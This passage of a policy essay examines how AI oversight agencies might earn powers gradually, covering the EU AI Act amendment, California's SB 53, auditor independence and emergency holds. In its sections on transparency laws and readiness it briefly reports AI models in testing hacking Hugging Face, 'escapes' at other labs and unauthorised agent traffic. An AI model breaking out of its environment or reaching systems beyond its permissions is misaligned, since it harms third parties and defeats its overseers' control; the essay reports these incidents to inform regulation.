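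A law can at least make it harder for a minister to leave a positive readiness report unanswered. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act, contains a useful model. When national authorities ask the AI Office to act on a system that only the office supervises, it should tell them within four months whether it will use its powers, or give its reasons for not doing so. A minister who receives a positive readiness report could have the same duty.

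A law can also grant a power one part at a time. The EU already does this with the private assessors that check some high-risk AI systems before sale. Each may check only the types of system for which an authority has designated it. The amendment also lets some assessors approved under other product safety laws check AI systems for 18 months, under certain conditions, to give them time to apply for full designation. An AI agency could similarly receive authority over cyber risks before biological ones.

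Finally, the conditions have to be hard to avoid. When the amendment limits one of the AI Office's powers, the office may not use a related general power to get around the limit. That rule binds only the AI Office, but an American version would also have to cover the Commerce Department's export controls.

### The EU's high-risk rules

The EU considered a readiness condition for part of the AI Act but rejected it. The condition would have applied to companies' duties rather than an agency's powers, but legislators faced much the same choice between a trigger and a date.

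The duties concern high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and border control. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Act describes the duties in abstract terms, so companies rely on technical standards to learn what they mean in practice. According to *Making digital regulation work* (2025), industry experts draft the standards, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. By late 2025, the standards and many of the national authorities and assessors were behind schedule.

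The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed in November 2025, would have delayed the duties until after the Commission confirmed that enough support was available. They would have applied six months after that decision for stand-alone systems and twelve months after it for AI in products. If the Commission had not decided in time, they would have applied anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

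The trigger was vague. Slides in a Council of the EU document describe it as a decision that "sufficient support tools are available", but "sufficient" is undefined, as it is when OpenAI uses the word. The proposal said that these tools "may include" standards, specifications and the Commission's own guidelines, without saying which were essential. Because its guidelines could count, the Commission would have been judging some of its own work.

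Industry groups disagreed about when the duties should apply. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the duties tied to standards and guidance. Two telecoms associations wanted a full year after the standards were ready. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, preferred fixed dates. Consumer and civil society groups objected to the delay itself. The EU's data protection bodies accepted that there were objective reasons for the delay but worried about fundamental rights and legal certainty, according to Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation*.

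The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, backed fixed dates on 13 March 2026. Parliament did the same that month, by 569 votes to 45, "to ensure predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The two institutions then removed the trigger and kept the Commission's final dates. According to the adopted text, the missing standards and authorities would have raised costs too much to justify starting in August 2026.

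This certainty may have delayed some protection. The law firm CMS reported that the standards were due by the last quarter of 2026. If the Commission had confirmed that everything was ready on 1 January 2027, the duties would have applied to stand-alone systems five months earlier than they now will, and to AI in products seven months earlier. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, also notes that the Commission's plan allowed an earlier start. The trigger could not have made the duties start later than they will under the adopted law. But companies would have had as little as six months' notice, and the standards might have been delayed again.

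Pressure to be ready can also lower the quality of whatever is meant to prove readiness. The European standards bodies fast-tracked some drafts by using a smaller group of drafters and compressing several steps. CMS reports that drafters inside those bodies thought this was likely to seriously harm standardisation.

The episode gives mixed support to fixed dates. August 2026 had been a fixed date since 2024, and legislators moved it with a law signed only 25 days before it arrived. But they had to change the date openly, and Parliament's final vote was 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions. Under the Commission's plan, officials could have delayed the duties until the final dates by doing nothing.

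The same law gave the AI Office more work without requiring it to show that it was ready. The office will supervise more AI systems and, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), may carry out remote and on-site inspections. The Commission had estimated that its version of the new tasks would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work. It has requested 38 new posts, which would cover the rest. Under the adopted law, the Commission should give the office "adequate" resources, but this does not override the EU's budget procedure, so the extra staff are not guaranteed.

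### Starving the agency or suing it

People who oppose a power can use a capacity condition to block it without voting against the power itself, which might be popular. They can vote for a smaller budget, wait for the agency to fail its test, and cite the failure as proof that the power would be dangerous. CAISI's budget is already well below what the Institute for Progress thinks it needs for basic work. There is no evidence that Congress meant to keep the centre weak, but a capacity condition would give the next Congress a reason to.

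The most direct reply is to guarantee the agency's funding. The law could charge developers a fee and pay it into a fund that the agency controls. The institute estimates that CAISSI's full set of tasks would cost $84 million a year, or about $17 million each if five developers shared it equally. That is less than 2% of the $1 billion in annual research spending that would bring a company under Anthropic's framework. But the public may not trust an agency funded by the companies it tests. Credit-rating agencies lost public trust in 2008 after the issuers they rated had paid them, as a Council on Foreign Relations paper points out. Setting the fee by law and giving companies no say in who tests them would reduce this danger, though a later legislature could cut the fee or limit how the agency spends it.

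If the law shifts the burden of proof, the power takes effect unless someone shows that the agency is unfit. This defeats opponents who rely on delay, but it does little against those who underfund the agency, because an underfunded agency is unfit and they can easily prove it. The law could disregard failures caused by a budget below the promised level, but an unfit agency would then hold the power. That may be tolerable when the agency is only demanding documents, but it would be reckless when it is holding model weights.

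A final start date prevents indefinite delay. It also risks the premature load bearing that Pritchett and colleagues describe, and legislators can still move the date, as the EU's experience shows. A final date suits powers where a mistake does little harm, such as an unnecessary request for documents, but not powers where a mistake could expose a model to theft.

Companies can also go to court over whether the agency met the condition. They could argue that the test was too easy, that the certifier was biased, or that the agency's best people have since left. If they could raise these arguments in every dispute, courts would have to review the whole agency's capacity each time a company challenged an order to hold a model. Lawsuits can come quickly. Legion Legaltech challenged the Fable 5 order 11 days after the government issued it.

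A legislature could require anyone challenging a certification to file in a single court within 60 days of publication. The regulator would keep the power in the meantime unless the court suspended it. The court would check whether the certifier had followed the law, without repeating the technical tests. A company could still contest the evidence about its own model at any time. These limits would make a bad certification harder to overturn, which is another reason to repeat the tests often.

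Numerical conditions would leave less to argue about than a phrase like "sufficient expertise," which invites lawsuits from either side. A court can easily check whether an agency found eight of 20 planted dangers, though companies could still argue that somebody chose the wrong 20.

### An illustration with four powers

The rules below are an illustration, and no government or company has proposed them. They concern an imaginary national agency that oversees five frontier developers. The law gives the agency's director a fixed term and funds the agency through a fee. Months are counted from the day the law takes effect.

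| Power | Condition | Certifier | Deadline | Lapse rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Outsiders fail to steal documents from its store | National cybersecurity agency | Starts in month 3 unless the store is unsafe; month 6 at the latest | New demands pause after a breach, for up to 60 days |
| Mandatory testing | In each field, catches at least 8 of 20 planted dangers and flags at most 7 of 40 harmless models | Audit office, using tests built by foreign agencies | Starts in month 12, except in fields where the agency is found unfit | Ends in any field where the agency fails two half-yearly retests, until it passes |
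| Inspect weights on site | Vetted inspectors; a staged attempt to smuggle out data fails | National cybersecurity agency, with outside testers | Decision due by month 18, with reasons; no automatic start | Stops at once after a leak or a failed test |
| Block a release | A year of recorded trial decisions; a working appeals panel | Audit office, after outside experts review the decisions | 30-day holds start in month 24 in any case; refusals need a positive finding, due by month 30 | Refusals become holds in any field where testing has lapsed |

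The limit on false alarms makes the test much harder to pass by luck. The competent agency, which flags 10% of harmless models, would stay within the limit about 96% of the time, while the novice, which flags 30%, would do so about 6% of the time. The competent agency would pass both parts of the test about 94% of the time, and the novice almost never would.

Information demands and short holds have final start dates because mistakes in using them do comparatively little harm. Suppose, in the invented units used earlier, that a 30-day hold does a tenth as much harm as blocking a safe model, and that a quarter of correct holds lead the company to fix the danger. Even the novice would then do slightly more good than harm, with a gain of about 0.10 per model against a loss of about 0.06. The law would have to forbid repeated holds on the same model, since together they would amount to a refusal.

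The power to inspect sites never takes effect automatically, because mistakes in using it may be permanent. The power to demand information is suspended only briefly after an agency fails, because the agency may then need more information, as South Korea's health officials did after MERS.

Suppose that in month 36 a new government persuades the legislature to halve the agency's fee, and most of its biologists leave. The agency then fails two retests in biology but still passes in cybersecurity. It loses the power to require biology testing, and it can only hold a model for 30 days over its biological abilities, not refuse to approve it. It can still demand documents from every developer and refuse to approve a model because of its cyber abilities, so the government has weakened the agency without disabling it. The audit office would publish the failed tests along with the budget cut that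 preceded them, so the damage would be visible.

A government could block the inspection power much more easily by withholding money. If it never paid to vet inspectors, it could delay the power indefinitely while still giving its reasons on time. The drafters could set a final date for the power to take effect, but then unvetted inspectors might enter a building that holds a frontier model's weights. The law could instead require access through the developer's remote interface, which would be safer.

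A lawsuit would do less damage than a budget cut. If the agency refused a model in month 40, it would be too late for the developer to dispute the certification that gave the agency the power to refuse models. The developer could still take evidence about its own model to the appeals panel and then to court. If it won, the agency would keep the power to refuse other models.

These rules offer little protection against a government that appoints a loyal auditor and stops inviting foreign testers. The auditor could pass or fail the agency based on whether it does what ministers want, regardless of its competence. Publishing the test models and the agency's answers after each round would let outside researchers repeat the scoring, though each round would then need new models.

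## Oversight while an agency is not yet ready

An agency can take a year or more to earn a power, and developers keep releasing models while it prepares. Anthropic had given selected users access to Mythos Preview by April 2026 and had released two successors by early September. Under the previous section's illustrative law, a company releasing a new version every three months would release about four before testing became mandatory and about ten before the agency could refuse one.

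### The cost of waiting

Agencies have been growing much more slowly than that.

| Change | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic goes from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 | 9 June to 9 September 2026 at the latest | Three months or less |
| AI Office looks for a lead scientific adviser | December 2024 to autumn 2025, with the post still empty | At least nine months |
| AI Office adds up to 20 staff | Autumn 2025 to July 2026 | About nine months |
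| AISI adds ten or so technical staff | August 2025 to July 2026 | Eleven months |

American agencies took about 100 days on average to hire someone in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Office of Personnel Management. A top-secret clearance typically took about another eight months in late 2024. A new tester might therefore wait almost a year to start classified work, unless they already had a clearance. Equipment can take longer if the agency has to store model weights, because the draft standard for the most secure storage has a target date of 2028 or 2029.

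The risk of waiting grows with the number of releases. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that 2% of models are dangerous. If five developers each released four models during a year's delay, the chance that at least one of the 20 was dangerous would be about 33%. This may overstate the risk, because many releases only refine an older model. If each developer released only two major models, the chance would be about 18%.

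Even people with full access can take months to understand a problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. They propose that each developer publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. A widening gap would be a sign that new models were arriving before anyone had resolved the questions about the last ones. A legislature could require both numbers immediately, but a company that did its own timing could start counting the build time late.

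### State transparency laws

Some duties require little of an agency because they fall mainly on developers. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with earthquakes and wildfires. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026 that also requires large developers to have an independent compliance audit every year, according to the accounting firm KPMG.

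New York amended its law in March 2026 so that it nearly matches California's, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the main remaining differences. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. New York's law doesn't protect whistleblowers, as California's does, but it requires developers to register and disclose information about their ownership and structure.

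*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that the law should first produce evidence about the risks, because acting too early may entrench bad rules and acting too late may leave people exposed. Two of the Carnegie report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

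A clerk can check that a framework exists, but checking that a company follows it takes much more skill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check that companies follow their frameworks. The state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing hacked Hugging Face. Neither this hack nor the similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed days later triggered a duty under SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to reveal it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting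 threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

The gap is mostly in how the law defines an incident. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in the hack. Anthropic's June framework uses almost the same wording, so a federal law copied from it might have missed the hack too. OpenAI has since asked California to cover models still in training or evaluation, and conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. This would require no more skill from the state, except in deciding which of the additional reports were urgent.

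The EU has a similar weakness despite its stronger powers. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the duty to report depends on the definition of one term and that its scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software package service. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

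Whistleblowers could reveal what companies fail to report, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who is protected. The final text mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who works on something else and notices a danger may not be protected. Anthropic's framework would protect all employees and contractors. The agency still needs some competence to handle whistleblowers' reports. Mississippi's nuclear regulators, for example, once revealed the identity of someone who had raised a concern.

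A legislature can also punish companies for lying about their safety practices, which is easier to judge than whether their models are dangerous. Under Anthropic's framework, a company would certify each year that it had followed its own safety framework and would face penalties for a material misrepresentation. A prosecutor would need to show that the company's statement did not match its records, but not that its models were unsafe.

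### National laboratories and staff on loan

An agency that lacks experts can borrow them. The American national laboratories already have scientists with security clearances and secure computers, so using them avoids the longest delays. The National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. Working with the laboratories, it then helped the company build a classifier that, by Anthropic's account in 2025, distinguished dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. This arrangement suits a danger the government already understands better than the companies do. It would help less with loss of control over AI, since the companies have most of the experience there.

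American agencies can also borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profits for up to two years, extendable by two more. The programme excludes employees of commercial companies, which protects the agency's independence but shuts out many of the people who know frontier models best. Developers can offer staff informally, as Anthropic did after the Fable 5 suspension, but an agency should not let those staff judge their own employer's model.

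### The White House accord's auditors

The largest experiment with borrowed expertise is about to begin. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It set no dates. On 3 December the White House announced some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

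| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a statement that the controls are meant to ensure, among other things, that models do not reach computer systems "in unexpected ways", which would be relevant to incidents like the July hack. But a company can easily hire an auditor without changing anything else, and these companies had four weeks to do so.

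Two of the six had already found evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), the company linked this access to the accord. OpenAI signed up four assessors, including METR, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the four credible but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

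Nobody has settled how such auditors should work. Avani Desai asks who will audit the auditors and calls this a giant loophole in the accord (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

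Qualified people are also scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team (quoted in Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). METR placed six people at Anthropic (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), while the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 to each of the largest American banks.

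### Whether auditors go easy on companies

Private auditors may be lenient with whoever hires them. The usual example is Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while collecting millions from it. Auditors can also be influenced by things other than money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and Anthropic can revoke their access. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law quoted by Krywko, calls embedding evaluators among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

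METR's early work shows that it was willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. However, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this protected information that could help rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing, but readers could not check its reasoning.

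Much better evidence comes from an experiment with private pollution auditors in Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The regulator was the same one as in the inspection experiment discussed earlier. Gujarat required plants in highly polluting industries to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

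The researchers studied 473 plants over two years and randomly chose 233 for a reformed auditing system. The reform assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Engineers also took measurements at plants still under the old system to find out how honestly its auditors reported.

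Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%, and a suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the reform, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. Plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement came from their incentives rather than from hiring better auditors.

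Because plants entered the reform at random, this is strong evidence that it worked as a package. It cannot show how much each part contributed. The comparison with AI is still uncomfortable for the accord:

| | Old Gujarat system | Gujarat reform | White House accord | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | Chance | The company | The company, or chance in high-stakes cases |
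| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | Presumably the company | Possibly a government or industry fund |
| Who checks the auditor | No routine checks | Independent engineers | Nobody named | An agency could rate evaluators |
| Who can penalise the firm | The regulator | The regulator | Nobody | An agency, perhaps only through a court |

The accord most resembles the system that failed, except that the Gujarat regulator could close a plant. That power probably explains why honest reports led the worst polluters to clean up. An honest report on an AI model might change less if no official could act on it, though publishing it would put some pressure on the company.

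The Gujarat reform would be harder to run for AI. An engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but two competent evaluators may reasonably disagree about how dangerous a model is. The agency could address this by testing whether evaluators find planted dangers, as in the tests proposed for the agency itself. There are also few evaluators to assign at random, and companies or officials may reject some of them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously.

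In a small market, the agency also needs to check a larger share of evaluations. Suppose it repeated one evaluation in five, chosen at random, and always recognised a false report. It would catch an auditor that filed ten false reports about 89% of the time, but one that filed only three about 49% of the time. If it repeated half the evaluations, it would catch the auditor with three false reports about 88% of the time. With five developers and two evaluations a year for each, the agency would repeat five evaluations a year.

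### Whether the agency ever learns

An agency that relies on auditors may never learn to judge their work. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose manufacturer did much of the safety checking for the American aviation regulator before two crashes killed 346 people. An AI agency could likewise end up approving reports it does not understand, and would then fail any capacity test that measured its own skill.

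Auditors may also hire the people the agency needs. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Together they would spend about $400 million a year, at least 26 times the budget of CAISSI, the American testing centre.

The repeat evaluations can still train the agency if its own staff carry them out. Five a year would give a small team regular practice on real models, and a mistake would be less serious because another evaluator would already have tested the same model. Staff could also accompany the auditors, as Indiana's staff accompanied federal nuclear inspectors before taking over from them. Anthropic's framework suggests that government evaluators might eventually replace private ones. A law could help bring this about by requiring the agency to carry out a growing share of the evaluations itself and giving it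 the auditors' methods and test results.

This reply depends on the agency having at least a few good testers and enough money to keep them. If a legislature cut the budget, the repeat evaluations would be easy to drop, since the auditors' reports would keep arriving. The law should therefore protect funding for the repeat evaluations separately. Even so, a legislature that already has auditors may feel less need for a capable agency.

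### Court orders and emergency holds

An agency that is not ready to block models itself could ask a court to block them. The agency would bring the evidence, possibly from a licensed evaluator or a national laboratory, and the developer could challenge it before a judge. The agency would need lawyers and good witnesses but much less authority of its own. Needing a judge's approval would also protect companies against an official who wants to punish a critic.

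The difficulty is the standard of proof, because American judges normally grant a preliminary order only if the side asking for it is likely to win. In the earlier example, a competent agency's alarm was right about one time in nine, and two independent tests raised that only to about 42%. A court that required a better than even chance would refuse most requests, including some about dangerous models.

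A lower standard makes sense for a short hold, which does much less harm if it is a mistake. With the previous section's invented figures, a hold based on a single alarm would prevent about 2.8 units of harm on average and lose about 0.2. Anthropic's framework includes a similar provisional remedy for imminent catastrophes, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. One possible length is 14 days, the limit for temporary restraining orders that American federal judges issue without notice to the other side. The judge can extend the order for the same period for good cause, or the other side can agree to a longer extension.

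With such a limit, the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 would have ended on 26 June instead of 30 June, unless a judge had seen evidence that justified continuing it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that there was no report of an expert-led evaluation. A written case to a judge would have answered part of that complaint, and the judge could have heard any secret evidence in private.

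Emergency holds on releases would not have stopped the July hack, because OpenAI had not released the models involved. A law would have to cover internal use as well, and the agency would have to learn of the danger in time, which depends on the reporting duties that SB 53 lacked. A two-week hold is also useful only if someone can test the model before it ends. The agency would need evaluators already under contract, with clearances and access arranged, because hiring one takes far longer than two weeks.
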